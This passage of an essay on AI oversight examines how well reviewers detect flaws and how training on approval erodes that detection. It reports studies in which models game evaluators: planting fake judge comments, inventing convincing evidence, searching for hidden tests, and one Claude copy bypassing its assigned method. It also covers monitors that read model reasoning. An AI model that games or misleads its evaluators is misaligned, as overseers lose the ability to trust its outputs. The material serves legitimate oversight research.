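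These rates depend on which answers count as wrong. Venkat and Anjali used an AI model to grade the answers against a reference, and when they regraded them with a more lenient version of the grader, the measured accuracy of the answers rose from 72.9% to 82.6%. But the main result doesn't seem to depend on these grades alone. On a second set of questions, the system withheld 54.8% of the wrong answers and 49.0% of the correct ones, giving an almost identical ratio of 1.13.

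The gap probably exists because the researchers planted the kinds of error that the checks were built to find, while the model's own mistakes were often of other kinds. Venkat and Anjali consider the worst failure to be a valid query that answers a different question from the one the user asked. In their example, a query counts the sites in a state by reading the location column. It returns 2 instead of 213 because staff stopped filling in that column years ago. A check for broken queries would miss this error, since the table and column both exist and the arithmetic is right.

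Dong and colleagues' experiment probably has a milder version of the same bias. They screened out eight of their 34 planted errors, either because expert opinion was unclear or because spotting them required knowledge from outside the video. The 44% detection rate therefore applies to errors that an attentive viewer could have verified. The meiosis mistake, which no expert caught, would presumably have failed this screen.

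Planted errors can also make reviewers look worse than they are. An experimenter might choose errors subtler than most real ones, or so odd that nobody would think to look for them, like the gorilla. Reviewers who know they are being tested might try harder than usual, which would make them look better than they are. Godlee and colleagues included a group who didn't know they were in a study, and found no significant difference between any of their groups.

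Researchers can test fresh reviewers on real errors that were discovered later, instead of inventing errors for the test. But such a collection contains only errors that somebody eventually found, so it leaves out the best-hidden ones.

### Estimating it from two reviewers' overlap

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish, needs no planted errors. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked. To count flaws, two reviewers check the same material separately.

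Suppose the first reviewer finds 10 flaws and the second finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 40%. If 8 flaws are 40% of the total, there are 20 in all. In general,

total ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both = (10 × 8) / 4 = 20.

Together the reviewers found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different flaws, so about 6 of the estimated 20 remain unseen. The first reviewer found 4 of the second reviewer's 8 flaws, which gives an estimated detection rate of 50%.

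When the overlap is small, a difference of one shared flaw changes the estimate a lot. With 3 shared flaws instead of 4, the estimated total would be about 27, and with 5 it would be 16.

More seriously, the method assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated, so it underestimates how many flaws remain when reviewers share blind spots. If there are 20 flaws, ten easy and ten hard, with the detection rates of 90% and 10% used above, each reviewer finds 10 on average, and both find about 8 of the same ones. The formula then gives a total of about 12, roughly the number they have found between them. They would conclude that hardly any remain, when about 8 do.

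The formula can also overestimate the total number of flaws. If one reviewer concentrates on the statistics and the other on the wording, they will find few of the same flaws even if both are thorough. False alarms inflate the estimate too, because each reviewer's mistaken objections add to the counts but rarely overlap.

Capture–recapture also fails when neither reviewer finds a flaw, because the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0. An overseer has to estimate detection rates from the pooled results of many outputs, then apply them to the output with no known flaws. Unlike planted errors, capture–recapture uses the errors that the AI really makes, but it can't reveal a flaw that both reviewers miss. Planted errors can, so the two methods are more informative together.

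### Absence of evidence

A review that finds no flaw is some evidence that the output is sound, if the review had a real chance of exposing a flaw. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle" and explains the reasoning. If a reviewer is more likely to raise a flag when an output is flawed than when it is sound, then the reviewer is also more likely to raise no flag when it is sound than when it is flawed. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the statisticians' saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" therefore can't be literally true, and that it should mean only that the evidence is often very weak.

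The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo puts more weight on the quality of the test. In her account, called severe testing, a claim is well supported only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. Mayo would probably call review by someone who misses three-quarters of all flaws a poor test, while Sober would count that reviewer's approval as a little evidence. The difference is small in practice, because raising confidence from 80% to 83% rarely changes a decision.

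Strevens accepts that a failed search is evidence, but doubts that it is objective. His example is an expedition that looks for fossils of an intermediate form between two species and finds none. If the form never existed, the chance of finding nothing is practically 1. If it did exist, the chance depends on where the animals lived, how often they fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right places, and scientists can reasonably disagree about these things. They will agree that the failed search counts against the form's existence, but not on how strongly.

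An overseer of AI is in a similar position, because s is an average over different kinds of flaw. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of factual errors and 10% of errors in reasoning. If three-quarters of an AI model's flawed outputs contain factual errors and the rest contain errors in reasoning, s is 0.7. With the proportions reversed, s is 0.3. One clean review raises confidence from 80% to 92% in the first case and to 84% in the second. Two people who agree about the reviewer's skill can therefore disagree about how much a clean review should raise confidence, because they expect different mixes of flaws. The mix can also change when developers release a new model, or train one on the reviewer's approval.

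Overseers can test their reviewers in a way that fossil hunters can't test an expedition. They can plant 100 errors and count how many the reviewers find. The resulting estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch may be too high, but it narrows the disagreement.

Interpreting a confirmed flaw doesn't require knowing s. Strevens points out that one fossil would settle whether the form existed, however unlikely the expedition was to find it. Similarly, an error that others can verify shows that the output is flawed, no matter how many earlier reviews found nothing.

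The best argument for trusting experts anyway is that planted-error experiments miss much of what makes experts reliable. In ordinary work, they can ask questions, look harder when the stakes are high and learn from mistakes that come to light later. An accountant who has audited small shops for 20 years knows where the errors usually are, and her approval may deserve a lot of confidence even if nobody has ever measured her detection rate. If she wrongly flags 10% of sound accounts, she would need to catch about 81% of flawed ones for her approval to raise confidence that a set of accounts is sound from 80% to 95%, and about 96% to raise it to 99%. Some experts probably reach such rates on routine work.

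But this argument relies on the errors being familiar. The accountant's experience is with mistakes that shopkeepers and bookkeepers make. If a new AI model prepares the accounts and makes different mistakes, her record is much weaker evidence of how many she will catch.

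## Which oversight schemes rely on evaluators finding no flaw?

Many of the main oversight schemes do. Developers reward AI models for answers that people rate highly, accept AI-written research after an expert has read it, and have considered training models to pass for human experts. Under each scheme, developers treat a flaw the evaluator missed as if it didn't exist. How much that matters depends on whether the evaluator could have found the flaw, which varies a lot by task.

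### Where silence counts as approval

Learning from human feedback treats a failure to notice a mistake as approval. A person says only which of two answers is better, and a mistake they miss does not count against the answer. The reward model, which learns to predict such choices, then applies their judgement to answers nobody has read. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), gives figures for an early model in his 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. OpenAI used about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 rounds of training, or six rounds for every comparison.

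Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that an AI usually evaluates whether a model's actions fit a written specification, and training rewards the model accordingly. He warns that this method depends heavily on which situations the oversight covers. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents refrained from manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had been taught.

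When an expert reviews AI-written research and stops reading without objecting, the work is treated as approved. Experts are more tempted to stop early when there is a lot to read. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts at once. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that human referees could not read them all in any reasonable time. About 42% of the main results had versions for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might have problems. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an AI checker on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one. The theorems may still be true, because mathematicians can often repair a faulty proof.

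AI companies plan to use the same kind of review for alignment research. Leike, now at the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people will be able to understand the work of a roughly human-level AI researcher because "it’s our domain of expertise after all". He also says Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on overseeing hard tasks that lack a clear standard of success.

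Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which nine copies of its model Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. One copy found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Anthropic's researchers caught this and other tricks and disqualified the entries. The company says any real use of such AI researchers will require people to inspect both their results and their methods.

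Four months later, Anthropic gave part of the inspection to another AI. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a monitor read about 1,600 records of Claude's research and found attempts to cheat in 39. The other 1,560 or so passed because the monitor found no such attempts in them. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. This may not last, as Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning.

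### Training a model to pass for an expert

In early posts on the website Arbital, alignment researcher Paul Christiano explored making a model indistinguishable from a person. A model that only does what its user would do is attractive for safety because it won't try to take over the world unless the user would. But most models can't copy people exactly, and *Against mimicry* shows how the closest copy can be useless.

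Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If the robot knocked them over every time, the best discriminator would give a collapse about a 5% chance (0.05/1.05) of being the person's work. It would give a ten-second stack no chance, because the person never takes that long. A robot trained to resemble the person would therefore learn to fail every time.

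In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes a way round this, modelled on GANs:

1. A person does the task in every round, while trying to look like the AI.
2. The AI tries to look like the person and has no other goal.
3. An evaluator, which is also an AI, guesses which is which.

The person would learn to stack the blocks slowly, and the robot could then copy that.

In this scheme, the AI passes when the evaluator can't tell it apart from a person. The argument is that the person always completes the task, so an evaluator that can tell success from failure could identify the AI if it failed. If such an evaluator can't identify the AI, the AI must be completing the task.

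These oversight schemes depend on the evaluator being able to tell success from failure, which Christiano states as an assumption. The assumption fails for radiologists in a visual Turing test when success means producing good training data, because they can't tell by looking at a scan how much a model would learn from it.

### When checking is easier than producing

The usual argument for relying on evaluators is that checking work is easier than doing it. Leike's 2022 essay gives many examples. Spectators can see who is winning a football match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. Reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, spend perhaps 12 hours in total on a paper that took more than 1,000 hours to write, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time.

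The NeurIPS figure is weaker support than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't show that a paper is correct, since both committees can miss the same error.

Sudoku is a clearer case. Solving a puzzle may take an hour, but checking the solution takes a minute or two. If no digit repeats in any of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, and the original clues are unchanged, the solution is right. Finding no flaw is conclusive because the check covers every way the solution could be wrong. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find.

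Research rarely comes with such a complete list of checks, so reviewers have to search for errors. Nie and colleagues tested an AI reviewer on research-level mathematics. Its AUROC was 0.68 when it judged whether a whole solution was valid, and 0.90 when it judged whether a particular suspected error was real and serious. The two scores come from different sets of judgements, and the experiment didn't test people. But it suggests that establishing that work has no flaws, which an evaluator's approval depends on, is much harder than confirming a flaw somebody has pointed out.

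Some errors become obvious when a program crashes or a prediction turns out wrong. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), is fairly optimistic about checking research based on experiments, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, where the main way to check an argument is to think about it.

An AI output can pass a test and still not do what was intended. AI-written code may run perfectly while implementing the wrong algorithm, which *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes as a major source of error. Eigner and colleagues warn of a similar problem in formal proofs. If an AI translates "odd" as "prime" when writing a theorem for Lean, Lean may accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person still has to check that the statement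 means what the mathematician intended.

Checking an output can also be as hard as producing it, or harder. To tell whether a factual answer is right, people often need to know the answer already. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them. Leike gives the example of a signature, which is easy for its owner to write but hard for anyone else to authenticate. He adds that buyers need expensive laboratory equipment to tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label claims, so poor products often flood the market. Code that might be dangerous to run is also hard to check, because reviewers have to find any hidden flaw by reading it.

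Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that alignment research contains many tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a more powerful one. In most sciences, researchers correct such misjudgements over time, as physicists did when they abandoned the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether". But developers can't safely test whether a powerful AI is dangerous by releasing it and seeing what happens.

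Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs doing research to make mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI testing a model for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. The team also expects training on human approval to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. They conclude that approval doesn't indicate correctness on these tasks. This is plausible for the hardest tasks but would be too strong as a claim about human review in general.

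### Sandwiching

Sandwiching experiments test whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task on which the model does better than most people but worse than experts, so its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. Non-experts then supervise the model without expert help. Afterward, experts check the results, or the researchers compare them with answers experts have already provided. A supervision method works well if it lets non-experts get nearly as much out of the model as experts would, which is the aim in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026).

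In an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who chatted with an unreliable model answered questions better than either the model alone or people working unaided. But *Confirmation bias* includes a reanalysis of their data showing that, on the factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest, which doesn't require catching any of its errors.

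The reanalysis team ran a new experiment on questions that few participants could answer themselves. Each of the 192 participants got four two-choice questions, covering medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on exactly three of the four. Participants answered 55% correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave when asked directly.

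These figures also imply that a participant's agreement was weak evidence that the model was right. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants answered 72 of them correctly (37.5%), so they sided with the model's wrong answer about 62.5% of the time. To average 71% accuracy overall, they must have sided with its right answers about 82% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.82/0.625 = 1.3, so a participant's agreement should raise confidence in the model's answer from 75% to about 80%.

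Questioning the model sometimes worked. In 40 of the 72 cases, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several questions, or did both. In 20 others, the model supported the right answer when questioned. In a second experiment, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. The team stresses that it tested only simple methods and that its results are weak evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

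*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, reports the most recent human results. More than 420 people recruited online answered difficult questions from existing tests, including some on detecting deception. This is close to sandwiching, though the team compared people with the AI rather than with experts. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, got 68.9% of the questions right, while a majority vote of the people got 49.9%. Choosing between the two answers based on each side's confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952 than the model alone.

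There was little room for improvement because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Even always choosing the better of their two answers would have given only about 78% accuracy. A stronger model would probably leave people even fewer errors to correct.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions it was least confident about. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. People benefited mainly from adopting correct answers rather than from catching mistakes. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not significant.

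Sandwiching can reveal only flaws that experts can find. If the experts miss the same flaw as the non-experts, researchers will count the result as a success. Bowkis and colleagues suggest also using research problems that scientists solved after the model's training cutoff, so that the answer doesn't depend on a new expert judgement.

### How far the radiology results carry over

The experiments on synthetic scans are less informative about AI oversight than their headline results might suggest, partly because overseers usually look for errors, not for signs of where an output came from. Looking for errors can help a lot, as it did when Schuit and colleagues asked their readers to check the labels.

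Radiologists also saw the images without any explanation, whereas an overseer can ask a model to justify a step and test whether its reasons are consistent. Such questioning helps only if wrong answers are harder to defend than right ones. *Confirmation bias* describes an earlier experiment in which models argued for answers that were right only half the time. Judges agreed more often with more capable models, which made the judges less accurate.

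Synthetic scans often fail as a collection, for instance because a disease is missing from all of them. An overseer who relies on many pieces of research faces the same kind of problem, though one who approves a single answer doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI isn't scheming. Suppose each paper would have a 50% chance of looking reassuring even if the AI were scheming. If the papers were independent, all ten would look reassuring about one time in 1,000. But if there were a 10% chance that they shared a false assumption that made them all look reassuring, all ten would do so about 10% of the time, and a reviewer could read every paper without finding a mistake.

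Another difference is that the synthetic scans were used by a learning algorithm, which can pick up a faint texture that wouldn't matter to a person. This difference disappears when people review AI training data. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, Claude's best method for improving the alignment of a large model consisted of just over 2,000 training examples. Someone reading them would be in much the same position as a radiologist looking at synthetic scans, because each example could look fine without showing what the model would learn from the whole set. Anthropic judged the method by training the model and testing its behaviour, which is the equivalent of measuring downstream utility.

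Despite these differences, AI overseers share a problem seen in the radiology results. Evaluators often check something other than what the output is for, and the flaws that survive are the ones they don't look for or can't see. Human evaluation still has some value, since people caught Claude's tricks and some participants in the sandwiching experiments exposed a wrong answer on a subject they knew little about.

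But when an evaluator finds no flaw, that is evidence only against the flaws the evaluator can detect. Suppose the earlier reviewer, who catches 90% of factual errors and 10% of reasoning errors, never raises a false alarm, and each kind of error independently appears in 10% of a model's reports. If this reviewer finds nothing wrong with a report, the chance that it contains a factual error falls from 10% to about 1%, but the chance that it contains a reasoning error falls only to about 9%.

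## What happens when a model is trained to win the evaluator's approval?

The evaluator approves more of the model's outputs, but the outputs may be correct no more often than before. Training rewards whatever the evaluator approves, including outputs with flaws the evaluator missed. The evaluator can therefore catch a much smaller share of flaws after training than before, which makes a review that finds no flaws weaker evidence that an output is correct.

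### Why the old detection rate stops applying

Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are correct, 30% have flaws that the evaluator always notices, and 10% have hidden flaws, which the evaluator never notices. The evaluator accepts 70% of the outputs, and 86% of those (60 out of 70) are correct. The detection rate is 75%, because the evaluator catches 30 of every 40 flawed outputs.

The developer then trains the model on the evaluator's approval. Visibly flawed outputs earn nothing, so they become rarer. Correct outputs and outputs with hidden flaws earn the same reward, so either kind can take their place:

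| What happens to the visible flaws | Accepted | Correct, of those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 86% |
| All become hidden flaws | 100% | 60% |
| Half become hidden, half disappear | 100% | 75% |
| All disappear | 100% | 90% |

In the second row, the detection rate has fallen from 75% to zero, although the evaluator is as skilled and careful as before. Anyone still relying on the old rate would think 86% of the accepted outputs were correct, when only 60% are.

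The third row is perhaps more realistic. The model has improved, since 75% of its outputs are now correct instead of 60%, but an accepted output is less likely to be correct than before training. To keep accepted outputs as reliable as they were, training would have to fix at least six out of every seven visible flaws rather than just hide them. Because acceptance rises to 100% in all three cases, a developer who sees only the approvals can't tell which has happened.

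A GAN's generator can likewise keep any flaw that its discriminator misses. But the discriminator is also being trained, so it may later learn to catch that flaw. Human evaluators adapt more slowly, and developers often keep a reward model fixed throughout a training run. Developers can retrain the reward model on fresh ratings between runs, but *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which each extra round helped less than the last.

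The discriminator also has real images to compare with, whereas someone reviewing new research has no set of correct answers to the same question. But the evaluator is looking for errors, and one who could detect every flaw would push the model towards correct outputs.

### The first test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge a model's outputs on two tasks with known answers, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

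In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases. Each problem had an average of 34 official tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

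Live human feedback is expensive, so the team used automatic rewards during training. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests. This was meant to imitate the evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

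Correctness barely changed, but people approved more of the outputs:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved | Mistaken judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

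Wen and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. Their abstract gives the increases in this rate as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, meaning percentage points. The relative increases were about 59% and 62%. The detection rate, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate, fell from 59% to 35% for reading and from 70% to 52% for programming.

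The 58.5% error rate in the first row is worse than guessing. Since the model was right roughly half the time, this means that evaluators approved wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Approval had therefore become weak evidence that an answer was wrong with that reward model.

The evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they tried at least as hard with the trained one. They used the full three minutes on reading questions for both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes when judging the trained model.

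The trained model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its code was clear enough that people could easily find the mistake.

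As a control, the team rewarded the model for being correct instead. It became more accurate, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### Problems with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe serious problems they found in the code. During training for the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The model itself was given only the start of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning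 to answer correctly, and could increase its reward mainly by making its arguments sound right.

Chandna's team reproduced the original training result, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts, and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. So the full passage explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the change in prompts must explain why accuracy stopped falling.

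According to the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators also lack the time and information to check everything. That is true of many evaluators, but the paper doesn't mention these limits and calls its training set-up standard. The reading experiment is better evidence about training in which the model can't produce correct answers and the reward can't detect them than about ordinary training. The programming result is probably more robust because, although the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, the reward came from running each program and so reflected correctness to some extent.

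The critique has gaps too. It retrained only one of the three set-ups, and it included no human evaluators, so we don't know whether people would have found the remaining 28% of wrong answers harder to catch. Accuracy can rise while the detection rate falls, as in the third row of the first table.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports results similar to those of Wen and colleagues. Training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured also became more common.

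### Later experiments with AI judges

Most of the newer experiments use an AI judge in place of people. This makes long training runs affordable, though people may not make the same mistakes as an AI judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model judged its solutions without seeing the correct answers. Accuracy rose from a little under 67% to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. Training on true correctness instead brought accuracy to 77%. When trained on the judge's approval, the model learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge, and nearly all of its solutions contained them by 60% of the way through training. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

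Accuracy fell much less in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), but the judge's approval became nearly worthless as evidence that an answer was right. A small model answered school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, then judged its own answers. Training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, though only about 20% were right both before and after. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers before and after training, but its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. This lowered the likelihood ratio of its approval from about 1.5 to 1.07. For someone already 80% confident in an answer, approval would have raised that confidence to 86% before training, but only to 81% afterwards.

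Judges not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. Even when Zhou required judges from three different model families to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. Adding reviewers helps little when the model has learned to make mistakes that they all tend to miss.

From the start, AI judges' errors are often approvals of wrong answers, which are the errors that training rewards. In 14 of the 20 set-ups examined in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), such approvals made up at least 70% of the judge's errors.

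A better judge limits the damage. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models against judges of various sizes. These are the results for the smaller model after 150 training steps with three judges from the same family:

| Size of judge (parameters) | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
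| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Even the largest of these judges accepted nearly half of the model's wrong answers late in training, up from 16% at the start. In one wrong answer it accepted, the larger model did every step correctly until the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

As a control, Wang rewarded true correctness. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, while the smaller model showed no clear gain. So the judge can't fully explain why the smaller model failed to improve, but it can explain the steep falls in the first two rows, which didn't occur in the control.

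It isn't clear whether how thoroughly a model learns to fool a judge depends on the judge's own ability or on how far that ability exceeds the model's. Wang's 12 pairings of models and judges were too few to separate the two, and almost all of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged. Size isn't the only factor, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families differed widely in how thoroughly the model came to fool them.

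None of these experiments shows how much extra time would help human evaluators, because Wen and colleagues used a single time limit for each task. The closest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues. When they stopped their judge from reasoning before it answered and limited it to 50 words, the model learned to exploit the judge sooner.

### Evidence from current models

The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in the training experiments, and most evidence about them concerns automatic tests rather than human approval. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier coding models software problems in an environment where the solution couldn't leak. Nearly every model still looked for it, mainly on the hardest problems, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix or the computer's files for hidden tests. Gui argues that the models learned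 this habit in training environments where answers did leak, which is plausible but hard to confirm without access to those environments.

An older comparison suggests that training can teach a model to exploit loopholes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 did so 0.6% of the time, while a version with additional reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time.

But preference training doesn't cause every flaw in a model. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, is the usual example of a flaw that human approval encourages. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it at each stage of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. The models already had at least 92% of their final sycophancy before preference training. That training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average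 of 4.2 percentage points.

This is good evidence that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models. Human approval may still have contributed, because in the stage before preference training the models learned from example answers, and people may have chosen some of those because they liked them. The benchmarks also measure how often a model gives in to or flatters a user, not how often an evaluator notices its mistakes.

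### Why no intention to deceive is needed

Training a model to win approval can make its flaws harder to find even if the model has no intent to mislead. If evaluators more often approve arguments that contain invented statistics, training makes such arguments more common, whether or not anything in the model represents the evaluator or the truth. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that this kind of exploitation has a structural cause, so developers can't expect to eliminate it by patching one trick at a time.

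Wang, Du and colleagues show how closely a model's flaws depend on what its training rewards. They trained the same two starting models against two reward models, neither of which checked facts. One rewarded confident details, and the models trained on it invented details about non-existent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other rewarded answers that looked diligent, and the models trained on it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

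Sycophancy hardly changed under either reward model. Neither model penalised it, but neither scored it higher than a correct answer. This suggests that a flaw tends to spread if it makes approval more likely, and tends merely to persist if the evaluator just overlooks it. The first table's worst case therefore requires both that the evaluator misses some flaws and that producing a hidden flaw is an easier way to win approval than getting the answer right.

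Training a model to win a judge's approval can also counteract an intention to mislead. When Kenton and colleagues instructed their model to give wrong answers, its accuracy still rose during training to about the same peak as without the instruction, apparently because correct answers won approval more easily. Later in training, the model learned to exploit the judge anyway.

Wen and colleagues tested a program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognising when a model built to write flawed code on a secret signal was doing so, but little better than guessing at finding the errors of the model they had trained to win evaluators' approval. A search for deceptive intent may therefore miss flaws that arose through selection for approval.

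A model could still learn to deceive on purpose if that earned more reward. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for changing a listener's beliefs, and false claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The results alone can't show whether the models had anything like an intention to deceive.

### When training also makes outputs more correct

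Supporters of learning from human feedback can reasonably reply that being correct is often the best way to win approval. The corrected reading experiment and the early part of Kenton and colleagues' training run support this, since accuracy rose in both even though it wasn't rewarded directly. If evaluators can recognise most errors and the model can avoid them, training on approval should mostly reduce errors.

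The effect of this training depends largely on whether the model can answer the question correctly. When it can't, it can win approval only with wrong answers that look right. This is probably why accuracy rose in the reading experiment once the model could see the whole passage, and it fits Gui's finding that coding models look for shortcuts mainly on the hardest problems.

Zhou expresses part of this as a limit on how far the share of answers a judge accepts can exceed A, the share that are correct. The limit is 1 − A, because even a judge who accepts everything is wrong only about the incorrect answers. With 20% of answers correct, the excess can reach 80 percentage points, and in Zhou's experiment it reached about 74. When a model of the same size wrote out its reasoning and got 84% right, the limit was 16 points and the excess was about 9.

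The limit leaves less room for inflated approval when a model is highly accurate, but it doesn't make the model's remaining errors easier to find. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers from the model that wrote out its reasoning. A more capable model may also be given harder questions, on which it is less accurate and the evaluator is less able to check its answers.

The length of training also matters. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a developer who stopped at the peak would have kept a real improvement. But the developer couldn't have identified the peak from the reward alone. That required the correct answers, which developers don't have on the tasks where they most need human judgement.

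In Wang, Du and colleagues' experiments, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality, as judged by stronger reward models. Quality rose at first, then levelled off instead of collapsing. They attribute this to a standard penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. With such a penalty, training may make approval less informative without making the outputs worse.

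Giving evaluators better information can make training more likely to produce real improvement. *RLHS* (2025) collected feedback after showing evaluators a simulation of what would happen if a user followed the model's advice. Models trained on this feedback served users better than models trained on immediate reactions, and users were about as satisfied. Occasional checks against a more reliable standard also help. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the ordinary reward with a stricter one on a random sample of outputs, and penalized the model when the ordinary reward was much higher than the stricter one. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones, even when the expected penalty was the same.

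## Can AI critics and debate make a lack of objections informative?

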